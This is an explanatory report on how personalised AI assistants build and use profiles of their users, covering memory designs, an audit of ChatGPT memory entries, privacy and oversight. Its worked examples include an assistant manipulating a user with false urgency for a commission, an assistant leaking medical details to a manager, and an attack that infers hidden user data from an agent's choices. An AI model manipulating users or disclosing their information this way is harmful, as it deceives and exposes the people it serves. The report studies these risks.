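# How personalised AI assistants model their users, and the risks when people cannot check every action

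## What it means for an assistant to model its user

A personalised AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks for one person over months or years, using information about that person to adapt its answers and actions. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2026), a summary of a 2024 paper by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, defines an advanced assistant as an agent that converses in ordinary language and plans and carries out actions for a user in line with their expectations.

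Early chatbots kept nothing from one conversation to the next. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory in February 2024, and Google, xAI and Anthropic added comparable features during 2025, according to *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember* (Ireri, 2025). With memory, users have to repeat themselves much less, but the assistant also builds up a picture of them that they can see only in part and that can shape its advice about money, health or work.

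### Language models, prompts and agents

The core of an assistant is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Developers train the model rather than writing its rules by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of training for non-specialists. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the strengths of the connections between its computing units) when it makes mistakes. In post-training, developers refine the model for use, often through training by reward, also called reinforcement learning. Each output earns a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The score for a maths problem can come from checking the answer, but for most conversation it comes from people's judgements of which replies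 they prefer.

Chatting with a user does not normally change a model's weights. The model responds to the text in its context window, the limited amount of material it can process at once, which Ireri compares to human working memory. Besides the user's latest message, the software around the model inserts earlier messages and a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that accompanies every request. Many companies let users add their own preferences to these instructions, according to Sampson and Bogen's *It's (Getting) Personal* (2025), a brief for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US policy organisation. When a chatbot uses a name from ten minutes ago, the software has usually pasted the earlier messages back in. For the chatbot to use the name again next month, the software has to save it outside the context window and reinsert it later. Information kept in this way is the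 assistant's memory.

A model that only returns text can give advice but cannot book anything. An agent connects a model to tools such as a web browser, a calendar or a payment service. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent selects an action, the action changes something in the outside world, and the result feeds into the next selection. In the survey's notation, the selection rule is π(a | s, h), the probability of action a given the state of the outside world s and the agent's accumulated context h. For a personalised agent, the rule becomes π(a | s, h, p), where p stands for the user's preferences, so the same task can end differently for two people.

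### The user model

Information about a user can take the form of a list of facts, a written summary, a database or a string of numbers, so its format is a poor guide to what counts as a user model. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, define the user model by its role in a decision instead. It is whatever user-specific information the system brings to bear when it answers or acts. In a simplified form of their notation, S is the state the system has stored about the user and q is a request. From S the software assembles C, the part that bears on this request, which may be an excerpt or something computed from the stored material. The agent then produces an output o, either a reply or a visible action, with probability

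p(o | q, C).

The bar means "given". The expression is a probability because a language model can answer the same request in different ways. Personalisation means changing replies or actions according to the user model. When q stays the same and C changes, different outputs become likely.

Suppose someone types "Book a table for four on Friday." The request leaves out the price, the neighbourhood, the type of food and whether anyone avoids meat, and the agent has to settle all of these before it can book. Its stored records might hold two years of conversation, in which the user mentioned being vegetarian, complained about a noisy bar, moved house and worried about a debt. For this request, the software might give the model only the diet, the address and the dislike of noise. The agent then books a quiet vegetarian place near the new house. Without these details, the same model would choose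 something typical for the city, perhaps a steakhouse.

The guess can also be wrong. The dinner may be for clients who want the steakhouse, or the user may have started eating meat again.

Li and colleagues use a similar restaurant case and caution that such a choice does not always reveal the user model. If the user had asked for a vegetarian restaurant, the booking would be no evidence about the user model, because the request had already specified the diet. Even an unrequested vegetarian choice might reflect the local context or the model's general tendencies. Telling these explanations apart takes several choices across different tasks, which their UMPeek attack uses to recover hidden information about a user.

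Memory and the user model overlap but are not the same. A preference that the software saved two years ago and never retrieves is memory, but it has no effect on any answer. Li and colleagues limit S to information the system retained before the request. The test of role also covers information that was never saved. For example, a model may infer from someone's phrasing that they are a tourist and answer accordingly. That information exists only in the numbers the model computes while it reads.

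Some of the information in a user model comes directly from the user, and some is guessed. Xu and colleagues distinguish preferences that people state from preferences that a system infers from behaviour. Stated preferences are often more informative, but people state few of them, so developers frequently use inferred ones.

### Why people want it

The Friday booking shows most of the appeal. Sampson and Bogen describe assistants that give relevant answers without making users spell out every detail, and that tailor explanations to users' professional backgrounds. A single default manner, chosen by a few developers, is also unlikely to suit hundreds of millions of people with different customs and beliefs. Ireri quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who in April 2025 promised "AI systems that get to know you over your life". Even Bogen, a critic, admits in *Personalized AI is rerunning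 the worst part of social media's playbook* that things would be easier if AI models had access to past work, calendars, texts and the contents of the fridge.

Companies also have an incentive to model their users, because doing so helps keep them as customers. Bogen argues that language models from different firms work in much the same way, so customers can easily switch to a better one, but an assistant that already holds years of personal detail is harder to leave.

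### Advertising and recommendation profiles

Social media and advertising companies were profiling individuals long before chatbots had memory. A staff report by the US consumer protection agency, the FTC (2024), examined nine social media and video companies. Most collected or inferred demographic facts, usually age, gender and language. Some kept interest categories as specific as "newlyweds" or "divorce support". Most of the companies that sold targeted advertising also bought data on matters such as household income from data brokers and other sources. Several companies could not give the agency a short list of the attributes they tracked, and some sent spreadsheets listing thousands.

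Sampson and Bogen note that user modelling in an assistant is technically similar, in that software condenses a person's behaviour into a form that a model can process. The companies in the FTC's study inferred interests largely from what people watched, searched for, liked or posted, and most counted the messages a user sent or received. An assistant instead works from the content of private conversations, in which people paste in blood test results, ask for help with a budget or describe a quarrel at home, often giving their reasons in full sentences.

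Assistants also differ from advertising and recommendation systems in their output. Those systems typically use a profile to choose which existing item to show, such as a video or an advertisement for shoes. An assistant writes the words itself, in the same voice it used to explain a blood test the day before, and if it is an agent it can also place the order. A wrong guess by a recommendation system often means only a moment's extra scrolling, but an agent that guesses wrong can make a non-refundable booking.

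Bogen, who has studied the older systems for nearly a decade, points to some that withheld information about housing opportunities because of encoded stereotypes, and expects assistants to repeat the pattern. Bogen bases this forecast on analogy with the older systems and on the companies' commercial incentives, not on any measurement of discrimination by assistants.

### Persuasion and manipulation

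Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is unfair persuasion that works by deceiving people, exploiting a weakness or bypassing their judgement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion by the process used. In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about the goal and gives people facts and reasons that they can weigh and reject. Manipulation bypasses that weighing, for example by playing on a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, which deliberately causes a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. Coercion, which forcibly removes options, and nudging, which changes how options are arranged, are both distinct from manipulation.

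In the dinner example, the assistant might write, "This place has six vegetarian mains and is ten minutes from your house." This is persuasion that draws on personal information, and there is nothing wrong with it if it is true. But suppose the restaurant pays the assistant's provider a commission, and the user model includes the user's dread of letting friends down. The assistant manipulates the user if it writes that the friends will be disappointed unless the user confirms within five minutes, when tables are free all evening. Both messages draw on the user model, so personalisation alone does not show whether an assistant is persuading or manipulating.

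Akbulut and colleagues also separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome. They argue that manipulation wrongs a person even if it fails, because it tries to subvert their ability to decide. Harm in the outcome occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the resulting change works against the person's interests. This distinction matters for measurement because, across nine experiments with 10,101 participants, the frequency of manipulative cues in the model's messages did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. Counting those cues is therefore a poor way to estimate how many people were successfully manipulated.

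The boundary between rational persuasion and manipulation is disputed. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) examines the popular idea that manipulation is influence that bypasses rationality, and finds it both too narrow and too broad. Charm and peer pressure can manipulate people without seeming to bypass their reason. Taking someone's word for something involves little conscious reasoning, yet the speaker is unlikely to be manipulating anyone. Bengio and colleagues instead ask whether the influence works without the person's full awareness or understanding. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), whose framework Akbulut and colleagues build on, concedes that the distinction is hard to apply in practice because many conversations mix the two. Its example is a fitness coach who argues from proven health benefits, and the same coach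 could also use a little shame.

### Privacy as contextual integrity

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposes that people keep their privacy when information flows according to the norms of the setting where they shared it. By this standard, a patient who describes symptoms to a doctor loses no privacy, and an assistant does not violate its user's privacy merely by remembering what the user said. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes each flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle, or the terms on which the information passes.

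Suppose a user pastes blood test results into an assistant and asks what they mean. The user is both the sender and the subject, the assistant is the recipient, the information is medical, and the implied terms are that the assistant will use it to explain the results. A month later, the user asks the assistant to move a work meeting, and it tells the user's manager in a message that the user has a follow-up appointment about the blood test. The subject and type of information are the same, but the assistant is now the sender, the manager is the recipient, and the user never agreed to these new terms. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) calls this contextual migration, and argues that the assistant's legitimate access to the results does not by itself make the later transfer legitimate.

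Ireri observes that a doctor, a manager and a friend usually each know a different side of someone, and that a general-purpose assistant blurs the boundaries between these relationships.

Inference makes the norms harder to apply. Nissenbaum asks whether the norms that govern a simple piece of data are enough to govern what someone can infer from it. For example, a restaurant may properly learn that a guest wants no alcohol or raw fish, but this doesn't settle whether an assistant may infer from the same booking that the guest is pregnant, and keep that conclusion. Agents add to the difficulty because one instruction can set off actions across several services. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) reports continuing disagreement over whether to revise, supplement or replace the theory for such cases.

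### Who is in a position to oversee

Oversight is the ability of people to see what an AI system does, judge it, and stop or correct it. With a personal assistant, the user and the provider (the company that runs the system) are best placed to do this.

The user sees the request, the reply and whatever actions the assistant displays. Some products also show part of S, as ChatGPT does with its list of saved memories. The user normally cannot see C. Sampson and Bogen warn that when software has condensed a person's behaviour into a string of numbers, it can be difficult to determine which characteristics it has captured, let alone make them transparent to the user. But the user knows the facts, and only the user can tell at a glance that the Friday dinner was for clients.

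The provider is in nearly the opposite position. It runs the software that assembles C, so it can record what went into a reply, and it can compare behaviour across many accounts. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) traces how a conversation that the company retains can be flagged, reviewed and referred to the authorities. Yet even with a complete record of the booking, the company's staff would not know whether this user still avoids meat. They also could not read every conversation, since Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week.

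Closer reading by the provider would also create a new flow of information from users to the company's staff, a recipient users may have thought less about. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), an interview study about disability and memory in AI assistants, found that participants had detailed norms for what the assistant should do with their disclosures, but much sparser ones for the platform behind it.

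## How an assistant builds a written profile of a user

The written profile is the part of a user model that the software stores as readable text, such as a list of facts or a summary. The assistant builds it from ordinary conversations, in which users often mention personal facts while asking for help with something else. Suppose a user, Ana, never asks her assistant to remember anything. In January she asks for quick weeknight recipes and mentions that she has type 2 diabetes. In February she pastes in a budget and explains that she owes €9,000 on a credit card. In March she asks for help with a cover letter, because she is applying to other firms and hasn't told her manager.

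A series of steps determines whether the assistant keeps these facts and in what form. Most assistants with memory follow roughly the same steps, though companies run them at different times.

### From a conversation to a profile

First, a language model reads the conversation and extracts details that are likely to be useful later. *Personalize-then-Store* (Kim et al., 2026) calls these details "worth storing" and explains that developers either describe them in the model's instructions or train the model to recognise them. From the recipe chat, the model might write "Ana has type 2 diabetes" and ignore her question about how long lentils take to cook. The new sentence leaves out that Ana mentioned her illness only to get a suitable dinner, which is the setting that matters under contextual integrity.

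Next, the software compares the new sentence with existing entries. If an older entry reads "Ana cooks most evenings", the model can add the new sentence as a separate entry or rewrite the older one to cover both facts. Some research systems also arrange entries in clusters, trees or graphs (networks of linked items), so that a search for one fact also finds related facts.

Profile entries can become outdated as people's lives change. In June, Ana asks for help with a resignation letter and mentions that she has paid the debt down to €6,000, which makes two of her entries wrong. The model can delete them, overwrite them or add dates to them. Overwriting keeps the profile short, while adding dates preserves a history that Ana may not want anyone to have. Some entries also expire without any new message. "Ana has an interview on Thursday" is out of date by Friday, and software that edits memory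 only during conversations won't correct it unless the subject comes up again.

In July, Ana opens a new chat and asks for a week of packed lunches. The software now has to choose what to give the model. One method is retrieval. The software converts the request q and each stored entry m into vectors, e(q) and e(m), which are lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then ranks the entries by cosine similarity:

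cos(e(q), e(m)) = e(q) · e(m) / (‖e(q)‖ ‖e(m)‖)

To get the top of the fraction, multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. The bottom corrects for the lists' lengths. A score near 1 means the texts are close in meaning. The diabetes entry should score high against a request for lunches, but the debt entry probably won't, although someone paying off a credit card might want cheap lunches.

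The alternative is to condense everything into one summary and insert it into every chat. The assistant then doesn't have to search for the right entry, but every chat includes Ana's debt and her new job, even when she only asks about lentils. Many products combine the two methods.

Finally, the software places the selected text in the context window along with Ana's message. In the earlier notation, this text is C, the part of the stored state that is relevant to the request. The table shows what happens to Ana's three facts in one possible version of the process.

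| Step | Diabetes | Debt | Job search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract | Ana has type 2 diabetes | Ana owes €9,000 on a credit card | Ana is applying to other firms |
| Merge with older entries | Ana cooks most evenings and has type 2 diabetes | New entry, nothing to merge | Ana is an accountant and is applying to other firms |
| Resolve contradictions in June | No change | Ana owes €6,000, down from €9,000 in February | Ana is an accountant and is moving to a new firm |
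| Select for the lunch request | Yes | No | No |
| Place in the new chat | Ana cooks most evenings and has type 2 diabetes | Nothing | Nothing |

### ChatGPT's saved memories

*Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 account of its memory systems, dates the first one, saved memories, to April 2024, two months later than Ireri does. Saved memories kept a list of separate facts. ChatGPT added to the list only during a conversation, and OpenAI says it relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Entries also went out of date. The company compares the experience to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else.

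*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how ChatGPT saves memories using "bio", one of several tools it can call. When the model picks out a detail to keep, it sends the tool a sentence, and the tool stores the sentence and returns a short confirmation. Both messages appear in the data that users can export from their accounts, so the researchers could trace each stored sentence back to the user's message that came just before it.

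### An audit of 2,050 entries

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them. Dash and colleagues studied copies of their data that 80 ChatGPT users obtained under this right and donated to research. The participants came from Prolific, a site that recruits people for studies, and each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. About a third lived in the United States and most of the rest in Europe, and 58 of the 80 were men.

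The researchers found 2,050 memory entries belonging to 65 of the participants, or about 32 each. The entries came from 1,058 conversations containing 22,971 user messages, or roughly one entry for every eleven messages.

To find out whether the user or ChatGPT had started each entry, the researchers searched the user's message for terms such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget". Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message with such a term. They attribute the other 96% to ChatGPT acting on its own. This seems to conflict with The Decoder's news report *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, which describes the original feature as saving only what users explicitly told it to. According to OpenAI's own documentation, which Dash and colleagues quote, ChatGPT could save useful details without a request.

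The 96% is approximate. The search terms the paper lists are English, but 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests. It could also have counted messages that weren't requests to remember something, such as someone like Ana asking for help to save €200 a month. Neither problem is likely to overturn such a lopsided result. But the figure measures only who started an entry, and someone who never asked ChatGPT to remember a shellfish allergy may be pleased that it did.

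The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the GDPR's definitions and asked it to label each entry. It labelled 28% of entries as containing personal data and 7% as containing special-category data, the GDPR's term for data on matters such as health, religion and political opinions. Health was the most common kind, and 35% of participants had some health information in memory. According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT was trained not to store sensitive information proactively. Even if all 84 requests had concerned sensitive matters, the search would have found no request for about 60 of the special-category entries.

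The 28% is the least reliable of the audit's main figures. When two of the researchers labelled 100 of the English entries themselves, their labels matched each other's 88% of the time, but matched the model's only 74% of the time on average. The legal definition also covers any information relating to an identifiable person, so arguably every entry attached to a named account meets it. The model seems to have applied a narrower test, closer to whether an entry contained a name or an obvious fact about someone's identity.

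GPT-4o also found psychological content in 52% of the entries, agreeing with the human labellers 93% of the time. The researchers took their categories from work on theory of mind, the ability to understand other people's mental states. One of their examples records a user's fear of failure in major career decisions. But 73% of the psychological entries fell under "desires", a category that includes plain preferences and goals. Ana's wish for quick recipes would count. Emotions appeared in 14% and beliefs in 11%. These entries therefore mostly recorded what people wanted, which an assistant needs to know for planning.

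The audit's finding that 84% of memories were grounded in what users had said is based on word overlap. For each entry, the researchers calculated the share of its words that also appeared in the user's history, and the average was 84%. That history included earlier memories, which ChatGPT had written. The average was 47% when they compared entries with only the message that prompted them, and 63% when they used all the user's messages in that conversation. A longer text will contain more of any sentence's words by chance, so some of the rise to 84% is not evidence of grounding.

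In a second test, which comes closer to measuring accuracy, the researchers asked GPT-4o whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The last two groups together come to about three entries per person. On a sample of 50, GPT-4o's ratings matched those of two researchers about 94% of the time. Some of the unsupported entries were probably correct, because ChatGPT had taken them from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. That is a fair guess, but a parent shopping for a teenager might type the same thing.

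Dash and colleagues acknowledge that a small group of Prolific users may not represent ChatGPT's users worldwide. People who agree to donate their chats may also have less to hide than others, in which case the audit would understate how much sensitive material ChatGPT's memory holds. Every entry came from the bio tool, so the percentages describe a list of separate facts and may not hold for the system OpenAI introduced in June 2026.

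Another experiment gives a hint about systems that draw on more of a user's conversations. The researchers got openly available models to imitate ChatGPT's extraction, then also applied them to messages from which ChatGPT had saved nothing. The share of entries with sensitive content rose only modestly, from 28% to between 32% and 35%, but the number of entries would rise much more. The same models power Attribution Shield, a tool that rewords questions to remove personal details.

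### Dreaming

In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that it calls dreaming. It reads many past conversations and works out what ChatGPT should carry into the next one, without the user having to ask. For a year it ran alongside the saved list because OpenAI did not consider it good enough to work alone. The June 2026 version is meant to work without the list. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, this version continually updates a broad summary, though some users can still switch back to the old list.

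The Decoder describes the result as a prose profile with sections on subjects such as work, hobbies and travel. In 2024, Ana might have had three separate lines in a list, each dating from the chat it came from. The new system might instead write, "Ana started at a new accounting firm in July after applying for jobs in the spring. She cooks most evenings and is paying off a credit card." It is harder to predict whether the profile would mention the diabetes. OpenAI's help page warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if a user shares it.

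ChatGPT can use more information than the summary shows. OpenAI says the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that are not displayed individually. Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. It searches these sources when doing so is likely to improve a reply, and it may use a remembered location or diet to word a web search.

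Background synthesis also makes an entry harder to trace to its source. Dash and colleagues could match each saved memory to a single message, but a sentence in a synthesised profile may draw on ten conversations without appearing in any of them. ChatGPT can list some of the chats, files and emails it used to personalise a reply, but OpenAI cautions that the list may not show every factor.

OpenAI tests ChatGPT's memory against three goals. The first is to remember facts the user has shared, so that someone who has described their camera once can later ask what fits "my photography setup". The second is to follow preferences, such as "I'm vegetarian" or an instruction never to mention a certain person again. The third is to keep memories current. In OpenAI's example of a stale memory, a user who has returned to California asks for take-out that is still open, and ChatGPT suggests places in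 Singapore.

For the first goal, The Decoder reports success rates of 41.5% for the 2024 system, 67.9% for 2025 and 82.8% for 2026. Preference-following rose from 31.4% in 2024 to 71.3% in 2026, and Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives 55.3% for 2025. Scores for staying current rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026.

These are large gains, but the newest system still failed about one recall question in six and more than a quarter of the preference questions. OpenAI wrote the tests and ran them on its own product. According to its description, the right answer to each prompt depends on something in memory. Such tests can detect an assistant that forgets Ana's diabetes, but not one that brings up her debt while helping with a birthday card, unless she had already told it not to.

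The cost of computing had held the feature back. OpenAI says it cut the computing power needed to serve dreaming to free users by about a factor of five, and Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reports that free accounts would get background memory for the first time. It would therefore soon be normal for ChatGPT, which has hundreds of millions of users, to synthesise memories without being asked.

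### Claude

Anthropic has moved its assistant, Claude, in nearly the opposite direction. The older design, which a few organisations still use, summarised a person's chats every 24 hours and supplied the summary to each new conversation outside a project. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes the current design, which saves individual topics while the person is chatting. If Ana mentions that an interview has moved to Friday, her next conversation can use the new date without waiting for a daily update. Claude saves topics both on request and without being asked.

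On paid plans, Claude can also search old conversations, and the search appears as a step in the chat. Users can group related chats and files into projects, each with its own memory. If Ana keeps her job applications in a project, her other projects cannot use that project's memory, but by default her ordinary chats can. Memory also passes between chat and Cowork, Anthropic's product for delegating longer tasks, when Cowork runs in the cloud.

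Claude differs most from ChatGPT in what it leaves out. By default, it does not store information about topics such as health, ethnicity, religion, politics or gender identity. The first time it leaves something out for this reason, it shows the user a notice with the option to include such topics from then on. It does not store certain other details, including government ID numbers, criminal history and immigration status, even if the user asks it to.

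Claude would therefore not save the fact that Ana has diabetes unless she opted in, but it does save professional context such as her job search. Debt is less clear, because Anthropic bars financial account numbers outright but does not name debt among the sensitive topics. The default excludes the fact that Ana might least like to see resurface, but that fact also matters most for her lunches. Any rule based on categories will have this problem, because sensitive facts are often the useful ones.

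### Gemini and connected accounts

ChatGPT and Claude build user profiles mainly from conversations. Google's assistant, Gemini, can also draw on accounts that people have used for many years. Google says its Personal Intelligence feature lets users connect services including Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, Search, Maps, Shopping and YouTube history. The connections are off by default.

When an assistant can draw on a user's emails and photos, finding a fact when it is needed matters more than storing it in advance. *Building Personal Intelligence*, a Google paper (Venkatachary, 2026), explains that Gemini 3 can process a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, but that one person's emails and photos often exceed this by orders of magnitude. Google handles this with "context packing", in which the system searches the user's connected accounts and condenses what it finds to fit.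 If a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip, Gemini looks up the trip in recent emails, checks past restaurant reservations for the user's tastes, and combines the results with sources such as photos and earlier chats.

Ana's accounts might hold pharmacy receipts, credit card statements and interview invitations, so Gemini could find all three facts about her even if she had never mentioned them in a chat. Google says Gemini is meant not to make unprompted assumptions about health, though it will discuss it if asked.

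Such records are also easy to misread. Venkatachary's paper lists errors from testing and other known problems. The model may conclude from a receipt that a user loves heavy metal, when the tickets were a present for a brother. It may recommend the sequel to a book that the user returned the day after buying it, or suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner. Corrections do not always last, so a user who says they rarely eat steak may get another steakhouse suggestion a week later. The paper does not give rates for these errors. Most of the examples arise because a receipt shows what someone bought but seldom why. If Ana buys blood sugar test strips for her father, the emailed receipt looks the same as if she had bought them for herself.

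For most of 2026, people had no simple way to see what Gemini had gathered about them. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* that Google began rolling out a summary of remembered details in November. It sorts them into categories such as work, relationships and interests, and lets users edit them and view past changes. Google's support page listed the summary as available only to paying adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge also found it working on a free account abroad.

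### An open design with a fixed budget

Companies publish little about how their systems decide what to remember. Academic groups publish more, and one of them, In and colleagues, has released its code. They start from the premise that most research systems have a fixed memory budget and apply the same criteria to every user. Using the same criteria for everyone wastes space because people use assistants differently. Someone planning a honeymoon over several months needs the assistant to remember every travel decision, but someone who asks one idle question about train times does not.

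The proposed remedy, session-level storage gating, adds a decision before extraction. The system predicts whether each conversation is part of something long-running or a one-off, and skips the memory steps for one-offs. Ana's recipe conversations would probably pass the gate, since she will have diabetes for years, but a single request to shorten an email would not.

To test the idea, the researchers created 20 artificial users with an average of 54 conversations each over about 17 months. They marked the facts that each user would need later, and paired each fact with a question that a system could answer only if it had stored that fact. They also specified how long the system should remember each one. A stable preference must be kept until the user changes it, while a project detail needs to be kept only until the project ends. A good system would remember indefinitely that Ana has diabetes,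 but could forget her cover letter once she has a new job.

The system kept substantially more of the needed facts and did better on later tasks when it had advance information about which conversations mattered, but the gains were small when it had to predict this itself. Predicting what someone will want months later is therefore a bigger difficulty than storing the information. The evidence is limited because language models generated the users' habits and wrote both sides of every conversation, and the one person who checked their quality was one of the researchers. Real people may be harder to predict, since they drop projects without saying so.

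### Moving a profile between providers

Bogen worried that years of stored detail would tie people to one company. That worry is now somewhat less pressing because providers help users bring their profiles with them. In March 2026, Google announced tools for importing memories and chat history into Gemini, which *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) presented as a way to avoid starting over. Anthropic also offers a memory import for Claude.

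Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* supplies a prompt for the user to paste into their old assistant. The prompt is a request for every stored memory, in the user's own words where possible, and anything else the assistant has learned from past conversations. The user copies the reply into Claude, which extracts the key information and saves it as separate entries. Gemini works in much the same way, and Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* also describes a second method, in which the user uploads a ZIP file of old chats.

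The first route transfers one language model's account of a person, which a second model then interprets. Anthropic ends its prompt by asking the old assistant whether the list is complete, but a model can be wrong about that too. An outdated line about Ana's job search would look current after the transfer, especially if the old assistant had not recorded a date. The import can also lose details. Anthropic describes it as experimental and says that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work.

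### What the profile buys the user

The clearest benefit of memory is that a short, vague request can get a specific answer. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure in an underwater photography setup. Without memory, ChatGPT returns a long checklist covering several brands, and the user still has to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it names a trigger that suits the user's camera, housing and one of their two kinds of flash, and warns that probably no single trigger will work with both. The user could get the same answer by listing their equipment, but they would have to do so every time and know which details mattered.

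Memory also helps with requirements that people forget to repeat. In another demonstration, a user plans some free days in Singapore after a work trip. ChatGPT builds the plan around wildlife photography and quiet dinners, and reminds the user to check the hotel's air conditioning, which they had earlier said was essential for sleep. OpenAI chose these examples to show the product at its best, but the requests are ordinary and the improvement is clear.

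Ana can get a week of suitable lunches from a one-line request if she trusts the assistant enough to stop mentioning her diabetes. Once she does, a missed entry is more serious than it was when she explained her condition each time. If the assistant did no better on her requests than ChatGPT did on OpenAI's preference tests, some of the lunch plans would ignore her diabetes, and nothing in her message would alert the model to the mistake.

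## What a model infers about a user without being told

Ana typed every fact in her profile at some point, even if only in passing, but a language model can also work out facts that she never typed. Suppose she asks for a birthday cake recipe for a girl who has just lost her first tooth. The model can guess that the girl is about six, that Ana is her mother, and that Ana is therefore probably in her thirties or forties. This is attribute inference, which means working out a fact about someone from what they said about something else. It doesn't require a memory feature, because the clue and the guess can both occur within one conversation.

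### Clues in ordinary text

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which someone complains about traffic at the Industrial Area roundabout, a mall that was crowded before Maghrib (the Muslim sunset prayer), and paying 28 for snacks and karak (a milky spiced tea). They also remember coming home from school in 2010 and watching the opening of the Asian Games. The writer gives no city or age, but probably lives in Doha, because Industrial Area is a district there and the other details fit the Gulf. The paper estimates an age of 28 to 33, which in 2026 would fit someone who was 12 to 17 during the Games. This estimate has weaker support than the location because it depends on one clue and an assumption about the writer's age in 2010. A seven-year-old could also have come home from school that day, and would now be 23.

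*GraphProfiler* (2026), a system that infers sensitive facts from a person's posts, lists career timelines, children's ages and retirement as other clues to age in its instructions to the model. The model should accept indirect clues if they are concrete, but not guess from stereotypes, and should answer "Unknown" if the texts don't support an inference. Under that rule, the model can infer age from a retirement party but not from a love of gardening. The system reports income only as one of four bands, from low to very high.

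Deleting names from a message does little to stop a model from guessing personal details the user hasn't stated. *Beyond PII* (2025) reports that tools for removing names of people and cities are not very effective against implicit clues, such as the mention of a landmark that exists in only one city.

Personality is harder to check than age or place, because there is no official record of it. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) has a model note the emotional tone and telling phrases in what someone says, then score five traits, including extraversion and conscientiousness, from 1 to 5. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) compares a model's scores with a standard questionnaire and asks people whether they recognise themselves in the result. The questionnaire and people's own judgement of the result both depend on how people see themselves, so a model could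 match them perfectly and still repeat people's mistakes about their own character.

### How accurate the guesses are

Much of this research follows *Beyond Memorization* (2024), in which Staab and colleagues gave language models people's Reddit posts and compared the models' guesses about those people with what human investigators could discover. Larger models consistently guessed better, according to *Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 research post that describes the study and an experiment of its own.

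In that experiment, the researchers checked the guesses against facts people had given about themselves. They gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, about 300 words at a time from essays that users of the dating site OkCupid had written by 2012. They compared its accuracy with a baseline that used only how common each answer was.

| Attribute | Baseline | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.4% | 86% |
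| Education | 55.6% | 79% |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% |
| Age (over 30 or not) | 53.2% | 66% |
| Sexuality | 93% | 67% |

GPT-3.5 did much better than the baseline on gender, education and ethnicity. On sexuality it was right for 67% of the essays, while answering "straight" every time would have been right for 93%. An accuracy figure therefore means little without a baseline. Dating profiles make the task easier because people write them to describe themselves. Accuracy on gender was 90% for the profiles but 80% for student essays about set topics.

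An October 2026 experiment is closer to how people use assistants. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) took 240 profiles from a US national health survey and had Claude play each person in a chat about their mental health, while another model played the chatbot. They told Claude to treat personal details as private and not to volunteer them. A separate model then read each conversation and tried to work out 21 of the person's attributes, including age, occupation, medication and severity of depression.

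The model could recover between 33% and 41% of each profile. When it made an inference, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and at least one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. All but one of the conversations exposed at least one sensitive fact about mental health. Exposure was not concentrated in longer chats or among the most distressed people.

The near-universal exposure is less surprising than it sounds, because someone who opens a chat about feeling low has already revealed something about their mental health. A language model playing a 60-year-old may also give more obvious clues than a real 60-year-old would. Wang and colleagues found a similar overall amount of disclosure in real counselling transcripts, which suggests that the simulated number of clues is realistic, though the clues may still be easier to read than real ones.

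### Recognising the writer

Some models can infer who wrote a text, as well as the writer's attributes. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, the journalist Kelsey Piper recounts that in April 2026 she pasted unpublished drafts into Claude Opus 4.7 and asked it to guess the author, and it named her. According to SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026), Piper had logged out and used a private browser window, so the model had no saved memories of her. But Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) notes that Claude could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names.

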